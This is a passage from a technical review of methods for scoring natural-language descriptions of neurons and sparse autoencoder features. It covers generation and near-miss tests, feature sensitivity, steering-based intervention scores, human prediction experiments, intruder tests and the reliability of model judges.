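They scored 1,000 random features from one layer of each model or SAE. These are the averages for Gemma 2 2B:

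| Units and source of descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

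SAE features score higher than neurons on responsiveness and purity but not on clarity. Puri and colleagues attribute the clarity result to a cluster of SAE features whose descriptions are roughly right but not precise enough to produce activating text. The problem is worse in the larger SAE, whose features are probably more specific. A test that used only natural text would have missed most of this imprecision.

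They also looked at the Llama neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues selected by simulation score. The top-scoring tenth were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity.

### Near-misses

A generator can also write text that should *not* activate the unit. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, do this in an agent that interprets both a feature's inputs and its effects on the output. From the description, a language model writes prompts that fit and "boundary" prompts that are close in meaning but fall just outside. If Act is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and Bnd is the share of boundary prompts that don't, the input score is

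$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{2\,\text{Act}\cdot\text{Bnd}}{\text{Act}+\text{Bnd}}$$

Boundary prompts can show that a description covers too little. The description implies that the unit will be inactive on these prompts, but the unit may turn out to be active. The hard negatives used in detection instead catch descriptions that cover too much, because the tester already knows that the unit is inactive on them.

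For "'stop' after 'don't'", the boundary prompts might include "please stop", "bus stop", "don't go" and "won't stop". If a quarter of them contain "won't stop", Bnd is 0.75 and the score drops from 1 to 0.86. If the generator never produces "won't stop", the narrow description keeps its perfect score. Near-misses therefore correct the bias only as far as the generator produces cases the description left out, whereas a sample of natural activating text would contain "won't stop" either way.

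On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, the agent's descriptions scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE's. Some of that lead comes from the agent revising its descriptions against this same score for up to ten rounds, starting from 82.1%.

### When the unit is at fault

If a new sentence fits the description but doesn't activate the feature, the description may be too broad, or the feature may be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, distinguish these possibilities by leaving the description out of the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 passages that activate a feature and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding a machine-written description to the prompt made the new text less likely to activate the feature. Tian et al. attribute this to descriptions that were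 too general.

In an SAE with a million features, most of the tested features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with a standard interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. People then judged 62 passages that had failed to activate the intended feature, without being told which ones these were. They called 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it.

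If a feature fires on only half of such passages, probably only about half of the sentences generated from even a very good description will activate it. Reporting sensitivity next to the generation score would show how much of a low score is due to the description. Some of these features may also follow a narrower rule that neither the generator nor the judges noticed, in which case the features are reliable and better descriptions of them exist.

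Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Among SAEs of the same size, sensitivity was higher when more features were active at once. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite for the less common features of SAEs trained on GPT-2. When they raised the number of features allowed to be active at once from 32 to 128, sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497, while the size of the SAE made little difference. The two studies used different models and mostly different kinds of SAE, so it isn't clear which pattern is more general.

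Huang and colleagues created new text by paraphrasing each activating passage, which tests whether a feature still activates when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. They acknowledge that some features respond to the wording itself. For example, the invented feature would correctly stop activating if "don't stop" were paraphrased as "keep going".

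## Changing the unit and watching the output: intervention scoring

Nearly all the tests so far compare a description with the inputs that activate a unit. Ablation scoring does change the unit, but only to test whether a description predicts its activations well enough to replace them. Intervention scoring compares the description with what happens to the output when researchers strengthen, weaken or swap an activation.

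A description can pass the earlier tests and fail this one because a unit's activation depends on the layers before it, while its effect depends on the layers after it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write about war. The feature seems to promote the word "war" where a writer might mention a trade war or a bidding war. A description that mentioned only business competition could do very well on detection without indicating this effect.

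Such mismatches seem to be common. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens it makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, features in early layers mostly matched their inputs and features in late layers mostly matched their outputs, but few matched both. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for features that represent Portuguese. Several of the features they submitted, when amplified, did not change the output's language on any of six test prompts. "Portuguese text" may describe well when such a feature is active, but it is a bad guide to what amplifying the feature does.

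Suppose that amplifying the invented "stop" feature makes the model write encouragement to keep going. None of the feature's four descriptions, including the exact one, mentions this effect.

### Swapping a neuron's value between two inputs

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, first on when the neurons are active and then on what they do. The first test used 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fitted the explanation.

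The average precision was 0.64, the recall 0.50 and the F1 0.56. When the researchers paired the explanations with random neurons, F1 fell to zero, so the explanations contain real information. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. A weak correlation is partly expected because all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, but within that range, a higher score did not indicate a better explanation.

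The errors often had a pattern. One neuron was explained as "days of the week", but it was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". It tended to be inactive on days that did not follow "on". Another neuron, explained as "small or minor changes", was about equally active on big or major changes.

The second test treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron carries a concept the model uses. If a neuron carries the year, for instance, it should matter when the model completes "The year after 2023 is". The researchers would run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's value, and put that value into the run on 2023. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 2001. This is an interchange intervention, and its score is the share of input pairs for which the swap has the predicted result:

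$$\text{IIA}=\text{share of pairs }(b,s)\text{ with }\;\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the input being processed, $s$ is the input that supplies the value, $a(s)$ is the neuron's value on $s$, and $\tau$ reads off the model's answer.

The researchers chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover 27% of the explanations. They wrote two tasks for each concept, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense, and tested 256 pairs per task. Because a single neuron rarely matters much, they swapped many at once. They ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations tied them to the concept, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to 100%.

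On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the only exception, and even there the effect was far smaller than for neurons chosen by the correlation between their activation and the concept. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect, so choosing by explanation missed neurons that mattered.

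This is strong evidence against using those explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence against any single explanation. The researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer, and when hundreds of neurons perform the same function, changing one will seem to have no effect even if its explanation is perfect. The test also can't penalize vagueness, because it uses an explanation only to assign a neuron to a group. "Numerical values" and "two-digit numbers" both count as "numbers", although, as the researchers point out, "numerical values" could equally describe a neuron that detects numbers and one that compares them.

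### Guessing the explanation from the steered text

Paulo and colleagues score the wording of the explanation itself. They reason that a good explanation of a feature's effect should be easier to guess after reading text the model wrote with the feature amplified.

They start with passages that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first token where it is active. The model continues each passage twice, by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A second language model, the scorer, then reads each result, followed by a sentence stating that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The researchers record the probability that the scorer gives to the explanation as the end of that sentence. Over 30 passages per feature, the score is

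$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z\mid i)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z\mid g)\big]\Big]$$

where $z$ is the explanation, $x$ the passage, $i$ the steered text and $g$ the clean text.

Some explanations are more probable than others whatever the text, because they are short or use common words. Bayes' rule shows that this makes no difference. For any text $t$,

$$\log p(z\mid t)=\log p(z)+\log\frac{p(t\mid z)}{p(t)}$$

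The term $\log p(z)$, the explanation's prior probability, is the same for steered and clean text, so it cancels in the subtraction:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\log\frac{p(i\mid z)}{p(i)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\log\frac{p(g\mid z)}{p(g)}\right]\right]$$

The resulting score is how much more the explanation raises the probability of the steered text than of the clean text. Surprisal scoring uses nearly the same ratio, but on existing text. The explanation "English text" raises both probabilities by about the same amount, so it scores close to zero, and it could score below zero if the steering garbles the model's English.

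The invented feature shows what happens between the extremes. Suppose the scorer assumes that, given an explanation, there is an even chance that the text was chosen to fit it and an even chance that it is ordinary text. If $q_s$ and $q_c$ are the shares of steered and clean continuations that fit the explanation, the score in bits works out as

$$S=(q_s-q_c)\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{q_c}\right)$$

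| Description of the effect | Clean text that fits | Steered text that fits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: encouragement to keep going | 1% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Broad: positive language | 10% | 55% | 1.6 |
| Narrow: encouragement to runners | 0.05% | 5% | 0.5 |
| The trigger: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Vacuous: English text | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| False: recipes for rye bread | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 |

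The score penalizes both vague and narrow descriptions, as few tests on inputs do. The description that captured the feature's inputs exactly scores almost as badly as the false one. But the score can't be used to tell a vacuous description from a false one.

### Why the strength of the steering has to be equal

If the researchers amplify the "stop" feature more strongly, so that 90% of the continuations contain encouragement instead of 50%, the exact description's score rises from 3.3 to 5.9, even though the feature and the description are the same. Strong enough amplification makes the model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, and those are easy to describe.

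Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only at a fixed strength. They measure strength by how far the intervention moves the model's predictions for the next token:

$$\sigma=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{clean}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For each feature, the researchers adjust the amount of amplification until the average divergence is within about 10% of a target. They therefore amplify a feature with a weak effect more than one with a strong effect.

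They used two controls. The first was an untrained SAE with random directions. Its features scored lower than the trained SAE's features, and their effects stayed hard to explain even in late layers, where the trained SAE's features scored best. In the second, they shuffled the explanations among the trained SAE's features, which also lowered the scores. The second control is more informative for judging explanations, since the steered text and the steering strength stay the same and only the explanations change.

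On an SAE for layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose inputs were hard to describe had, on average, effects that were somewhat easier to describe. The feature that promotes words about reputation is one example, with a detection score of only 0.6. Researchers who discard features with low fuzzing scores will therefore lose some whose effects they could have explained. The correlation was weak or absent in early layers, where nearly all intervention scores were low, and in the last layer. The two scores are also for different explanations of each feature, one written from its inputs and one from the tokens it promoted, so the correlation doesn't show that an explanation that predicts activations well will predict effects badly.

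The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* calls intervention tests the most rigorous. That is fair if the description is meant to describe the unit's effect on the output, but a high intervention score doesn't help someone who wants to find the passages that activate a feature. The survey also treats surprisal scoring as a proxy for causal impact, which seems wrong because surprisal scoring never changes the unit.

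### Separate scores for inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give every description two scores. One comes from an input test, in which a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the first five have the higher average activation. This test is lenient because it is enough for one of the first five sentences to activate the feature. The broad description of the "stop" feature would therefore pass about 41% of the time, and the narrow one would always pass.

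For the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four settings of the feature, two that amplify it and two that push it the other way. The researchers do the same with two random features. A judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the description and the three sets of 12 texts and tries to pick the set that matches the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

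They compared three ways of writing descriptions. The usual one starts from the inputs that activate a feature most. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it favours. Token change amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. These are the shares of descriptions that passed, for SAEs trained on the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with margins of error of up to three points:

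| Description written from | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest inputs | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Token change | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| All three kinds of data together | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| The three descriptions joined | 39.1% | 55.5% |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that descriptions from inputs do better on the input test and descriptions from outputs do better on the output test. The first claim is clearly supported everywhere. The second holds for the Gemma features, but the lead in this table is small, and on one set of GPT-2 features the three methods were within 1.3 points of each other. Combining input and output evidence helped more reliably. The researchers also read the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma features side by side. The two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different parts that made sense together,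 in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in 13% there was no clear relation.

More recent results also suggest that describing a feature's inputs better does not necessarily mean describing its effect better. *SAEExplainer* applied both tests to features from two layers of Gemma 2 9B. At the first of these layers, replacing Neuronpedia's default descriptions with ones written by GPT-5 raised the input score from 62.7% to 77.0%, but the output score only from 62.7% to 63.3%. At the second, the output score rose more, from 57.3% to 64.0%. SAEExplainer's own descriptions scored 71.0% and 72.3% on the output test, although its explainer was rewarded only for activation during training. This may be because the explainer takes the feature's direction as input, which contains information about the output that example passages lack.

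The agent that Liu and colleagues built in 2026 writes one description for a feature's inputs, another for its effect, and a third for how the two are connected. It amplifies the feature in passages where the feature is already active, instead of on neutral prompts. It then looks at the tokens whose logits, the raw scores behind the model's probabilities, rose or fell the most. A judge marks the tokens that the description of the effect covers. The output score is

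$$S_{\text{out}}=\frac{\sum_{v\in T^+}a_v\,\Delta(v)-\sum_{v\in T^-}a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v\in T^+}\Delta(v)}$$

where $T^+$ and $T^-$ are the promoted and suppressed tokens, $\Delta(v)$ is the change in a token's logit, and $a_v$ is 1 if the description covers the token and 0 otherwise. A description thus gains for each promoted token it covers and loses for each suppressed token that it wrongly implies the feature promotes. Liu and colleagues added the penalty because their first version, which only counted promoted tokens, was "easy to game" with broad descriptions.

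Suppose the "stop" feature raises "believing" by 4, "hoping" by 3, "trying" by 2 and "Tuesday" by 1, and lowers "lovely" by 3, "delicious" by 2 and "invoice" by 1. "Encouragement to keep going" covers the first three tokens and scores 0.9. "Positive language" also covers "lovely" and "delicious", which the feature suppresses, so it scores only 0.4. "English words" covers everything and also scores 0.4. The penalty works on the broad description, "positive language", but an empty description like "English words" doesn't always score zero, as it would under Paulo and colleagues' formula. A description that covers every token scores one minus the ratio of total suppression to total promotion. If the suppressed tokens had fallen by only 2 in total, "English words" would score 0.8, well above the pass mark of 0.5. A broad description also isn't penalized for covering the many tokens that the feature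 leaves unchanged.

The agent's descriptions averaged 66.7% on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 27.8% for token change. As with the input score, some of that lead comes from the agent revising its descriptions against the score. The score doesn't depend much on which language model is the judge, since a second model agreed with the first on 87.1% of decisions about whether a description passed.

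Liu and colleagues then compared the input and effect descriptions of 215 features for which both had passed. The two had different meanings for 70.7% of the features. One feature is active on "tourism" and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", with no apparent connection. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain, because deciding whether two meanings are the same is a matter of judgment. When two researchers sorted 40 features using the same categories, they agreed on 70% of them.

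### How a poor description can still score well

Fixing the KL divergence doesn't fully solve the problem of how strongly to steer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measure it on a single next token, but the judge reads up to 25 tokens, and a model that has started to repeat itself tends to continue. They chose divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. At 1, a feature described as purchasing activities made the model write little except "buy" and "purchase". Arad and colleagues saw similar repetition with a feature that is active on the word "primary". At moderate strength it had no clear effect, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". A judge could easily match that text to the description "education", even though the feature has that effect only under strong steering. Stronger steering also affects other features. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) found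 that amplification in image models was most selective at fairly small strengths.

Text like this is unlike anything the model normally writes, and nobody has good reason to trust a judge's reading of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell their judge to look for words or themes from the description and to ignore the quality of the writing. That is sensible for noisy text, but it means a string of keywords counts as much as a coherent paragraph. Some of their steered texts were rows of digits, which would fit a description like "numbers" whatever the feature normally does. Readable text can also be off-distribution, because most features would be inactive on a prompt like "I think". Amplifying a feature there shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does in the passages where it is active. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing passages that activate the feature, as do Paulo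 and colleagues.

Judges can be reliable at the narrower task of detecting an effect. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a language model judged whether each of 191 texts showed the effect it had named for a feature. Measured against a human annotator, its precision was 0.90 and its recall 0.98. But such a judgment only shows that the effect is present in the text. Many other features might have the same effect, which the paper treats as a separate question.

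Length is a problem for Paulo and colleagues' score in particular. The log-probability of an explanation is a sum over its tokens,

$$\log p(z\mid t)=\sum_k \log p(z_k\mid t, z_1,\ldots,z_{k-1})$$

so each further word that the steered text makes easier to guess adds to the score. Cancelling the prior removes the general cost of a long explanation but leaves these gains. Some of them are deserved, because a longer explanation can contain more true detail. Mere repetition should earn nothing from an ideal scorer, which could already predict the second statement from the first, but a real language model may not be so consistent. An explainer could take advantage of this by adding words it had seen among the promoted tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens would discourage that, but it would also punish useful detail. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for length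 and think that shorter explanations are generally more useful.

Choosing among three sets of text has a different weakness, which is that the two rivals come from random features. Suppose the right set always fits the description, each rival set also fits with probability $b$, and the judge picks at random among the sets that fit. The chance of passing is then

$$(1-b)^2+b(1-b)+\frac{b^2}{3}$$

If "encouragement to keep going" fits a random feature's text 1% of the time, it passes in 99% of cases. "Positive language" might fit 10% of the time, and it still passes in 90%. A description has to be extremely vague to score much lower, and only one that fits everything falls to a third, which is chance. Random negatives have the same effect in detection, and the same remedy could work here, which is to use similar features instead of random ones. If the rivals were a feature that promotes praise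 and one that promotes congratulations, for example, "positive language" would fit all three sets and the judge would have to guess.

One way to test whether these scores are useful is to select features by them and see whether steering improves. Arad and colleagues scored features by how much amplifying them promoted the 20 tokens that vocabulary projection predicted, using that list in place of a written description. On instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with a score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Liu and colleagues tried the same filter on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where it did slightly worse than no filter. Selecting features by their agent's descriptions and scores did 23% better than no filter. The studies also used different judges, prompts and rules for choosing the steering strength,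 so the disagreement may come more from how steering was tested than from the filter.

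## Asking people to predict what the unit will do

Descriptions of units are meant for people, but in most of the tests so far a language model reads them. People can test a description by rating how well it fits some examples, as they did for Paulo and colleagues, or by using it to predict what the unit will do on examples they haven't seen. A prediction can be checked against what the unit does, whereas a rating shows only that the description seems right to the reader.

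### Predicting a model with and without an explanation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

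People can often predict a model's output without any explanation. If a classifier of movie reviews is accurate, for example, they can predict its output just by judging the reviews. Hase and Bansal therefore picked test items on which the model was wrong half the time, so that this strategy would score 50%. They tested people on inputs other than the ones explained, because some explanations reveal the output. They also required a prediction for every input, since an explanation that covers only a few cases could otherwise score well on those alone. The score was the change in people's accuracy after they saw the explanations.

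Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students about two classifiers, one for movie reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly improved the students' accuracy. LIME, which lists the features that mattered most near one input, raised it by 11 points on the income data. Showing a similar "prototype" case raised it by about 10 points when students had to predict the output for an edited input. The evidence is weak even for these two, because the study reported 20 overlapping comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance. The students also saw the same material twice, so practice may explain some of the gain.

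The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model behaved as it did. On the movie reviews, an increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings may have been unrelated to usefulness. An explanation that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve accuracy. People's preference for the higher-scoring explanations from Bills and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence than a prediction test would be. Fluent writing can make a wrong description more convincing without helping a reader pick out the passages that activate a unit.

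### Choosing the image that activates a unit

The best-known prediction experiments on individual units use image models, and the explanations are pictures instead of text. One kind of picture is a feature visualization, a synthetic image made by starting from noise and changing the pixels until the unit responds strongly. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compares feature visualizations with ordinary photographs that activate the same unit.

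In the main version, participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The ten people in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no reference images. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs, and experts did no better than laypeople.

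Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a simple baseline. Written descriptions need the same comparison. If people predict a unit's activity equally well from a description and from the raw examples behind it, the description may save them time but gives them no additional information.

Supporters of feature visualization argued that it isolates what causes a unit to respond, while photographs don't separate features that occur together, such as dogs' eyes and dogs' faces. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering part of a strongly activating photograph with a square. Participants saw two copies, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one where it lowered it least, and chose the copy that activated the unit more. The researchers recruited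 323 crowd workers, 50 in each of the five main conditions. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic reference images, 66% to 67% with other reference images, and 60% with none. The references removed only about a sixth of the errors people made without them, whereas photographs had removed about five sixths in the first experiment of Borowski and colleagues.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) again used the choice between two photographs, this time to test whether larger models have units that are easier to understand. More than 1,900 people made predictions about 767 units from nine models. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on one million to 400 million images. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every model. None did meaningfully better than GoogLeNet, the oldest,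 and the two newest designs did slightly worse. All nine models are small by current standards, so the result doesn't show what happens at today's scale.

The 80% accuracy also applies only to extreme cases, because the two test photographs came from the top and bottom of each unit's activations. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Some units that had been easy to predict became hard, so good results on extreme images are weak evidence of how well people understand the rest of a unit's behaviour.

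### Finding the intruder without a description

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied a similar idea to the features of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. The reader gets five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, with the active tokens marked. The fifth activates some other feature and has randomly chosen tokens marked. The reader has to find this intruder, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

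Two researchers who designed the test took it on 56 features. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Because they designed the test, they may well do better than other readers would.

This test grades the feature rather than a description of it, so it can help explain a low score on tests that use the description. If people can find the intruder among the examples but can't predict the feature's activations from its description, the description is probably at fault. If they can't do either, the feature may have no pattern that people can see. A feature can also pass this test without having any short description, which is why Paulo and Belrose object to making a written sentence part of the definition of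 interpretability.

In another version of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but the intruder does so at a different strength. If features were either on or off and had one meaning, nobody should be able to find the intruder except by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest. So for at least some features, a description that only states when the feature is active is incomplete.

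### What a broad description scores

Whether a forced choice penalizes vagueness depends on the foil, which is the wrong option. Suppose a description covers a share $r$ of the activating inputs and a share $f$ of the foils. A person who follows it exactly, and guesses when it fits both options or neither, is right with probability

$$r(1-f)+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[rf+(1-r)(1-f)\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+r-f)$$

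This is balanced accuracy again, with the foils as the inactive inputs, so Oikarinen and colleagues classify the 2023 experiment as roughly a measurement of AUC. The descriptions of the invented "stop" feature therefore get the same scores as on detection. The broad description scores 0.995 with random foils but 0.50 if every foil contains "stop", and the narrow one scores 0.80 with either kind of foil.

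The intruder test gives different results. The table shows the expected accuracy for a reader who also gets a description and picks at random among the passages that don't fit it, or among all five if they all fit.

| Description | Random intruder | Intruder contains "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 |
| Broad: the word "stop" | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 0.46 | 0.46 |
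| Vacuous: English text | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False: recipes for rye bread | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The intruder test penalizes the narrow description more than a two-way choice does, because a reader using that description will also mistake any passage with "won't stop" for an intruder. When the intruder is chosen at random, the test is as lenient towards the broad description as the two-way choice. It is also lenient when there is no description, because a reader who only notices that four passages have "stop" marked will identify the intruder without learning anything about "don't" or "won't".

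The foils in the main vision experiments were easy in this sense because they came from the images that activated a unit least. A person who thought a unit for dogs' snouts responded to animals in general would usually have chosen correctly. Using less extreme photographs doesn't fully fix this, since two images can activate a unit to a similar degree and look nothing alike. In the occlusion experiment, both options were copies of the same photograph, so knowing its general subject didn't help.

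A benchmark in *From Activation to Intervention* uses foils that are chosen to look similar. Each pair of photographs is more alike, according to the vision model's own representation, than 99% of random pairs, but one activates the SAE feature less than 15% as strongly as the other. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, takes the person's place and picks the image with the higher activation. For each combination of vision model and image collection, the benchmark has 1,000 features with five pairs each. These are the results for features of the vision model DINOv3:

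| Explanation | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus images reconstructed after changing the feature | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The sentences did worst, especially on birds and cars, where telling two images apart takes finer detail. This is partly because GPT-5.6-Terra wrote them after seeing only strongly activating images. In a smaller comparison on 200 bird features, sentences written from those images scored 62.9%, about the same as the images themselves (63.4%). Adding weakly activating images raised the scores to 67.3% for sentences and 69.4% for images. Adding the reconstructed images as well left sentences at 67.1% but raised images to 72.9%. Contrasting examples therefore lead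 to better descriptions, but a single sentence can convey only part of what they show.

A prediction test can detect differences between explanations that an automatic score misses. For the same 200 features, the CLIP score, a common automatic measure of how well a text matches an image, stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 for all four sets of sentences, although some sets led to clearly better predictions than others.

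### How much people and models can guess

The published comparison has no condition without an explanation, so it is unclear how much the sentences contributed to the 62.8% for birds. People can beat chance without any information about the unit. In the occlusion experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area. An accuracy of 67% is well above chance but only four points above these rules.

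Language models can guess even more from what they already know. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had them predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the models scored above 0.7 when told only the task and the class names. Half of the test items were ones the classifier got wrong, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a model has to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Balancing the test as Hase and Bansal did therefore isn't enough if the predictor tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

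Explanations added little to these scores. In a task about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the class "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both sets of explanations scored 0.712. Replacing the class names with labels like "Class_1" stopped the models from solving the task directly, but then the best explanation just revealed which class each label stood for.

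Features have no class names, so this exact shortcut doesn't apply to them. A scorer may still guess that the more striking of two images is the one that activates the feature. The simplest safeguard is to run the same test without a description and credit a description only with the improvement over that baseline.

### When a model can stand in for people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or about $3.60 per unit. At that price, testing the 16 million features that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4 would cost over $57 million.

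That budget also buys only about 30 responses per unit. If people are right 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. This is precise enough for an average over many units, but not for choosing between two descriptions of the same unit. A tester would need about 200 responses for each description to reliably distinguish one that gives 80% accuracy from one that gives 90%.

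Scoring at scale therefore requires model judges. On the intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the 56 features had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, close to the 0.87 that Paulo and Belrose report between two people on a smaller set of 40 features. Claude mostly scored features lower than people did, so it was better at ranking features than at measuring how understandable they are to a person. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time.

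People and model judges agree less when they do different tasks. Human intruder scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, though both figures are rough because they come from 56 features. A model judge is most credible when people have done the same task on a sample of the same kind of unit. That sample should include descriptions as well as raw examples, because a model might use a description in ways that people can't.

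Agreement among several models is a poor substitute for that check. Three of the models that Poché and colleagues tested gave the same answer about 85% of the time, largely because they shared prior knowledge of the task. The largest had about 15 billion parameters, and none used step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may make better use of the explanations.

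## High scores that say little about the explanation

Language models could predict a classifier's outputs with little help from explanations because they already knew the task. A related problem in scoring descriptions of neurons and features is that the test examples can give away the answers. Chen looked for such giveaways in public scoring data by testing simple rules. These rules use only the layout of the examples, such as which tokens are marked, and ignore the explanation and the words of the passage.

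### Answers in the layout of the test

Neuronpedia stores the fuzzing runs behind many of its scores. For an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, each passage in these runs is a 17-token window around the feature's strongest activation. Across 500 random features, the strongest activation was on the middle token in 91.3% of the activating passages. Predicting an activation only on the middle token of every passage gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

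If a feature is silent on all other tokens, this rule's score is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-1/n}{1-1/n+\kappa^2}}$$

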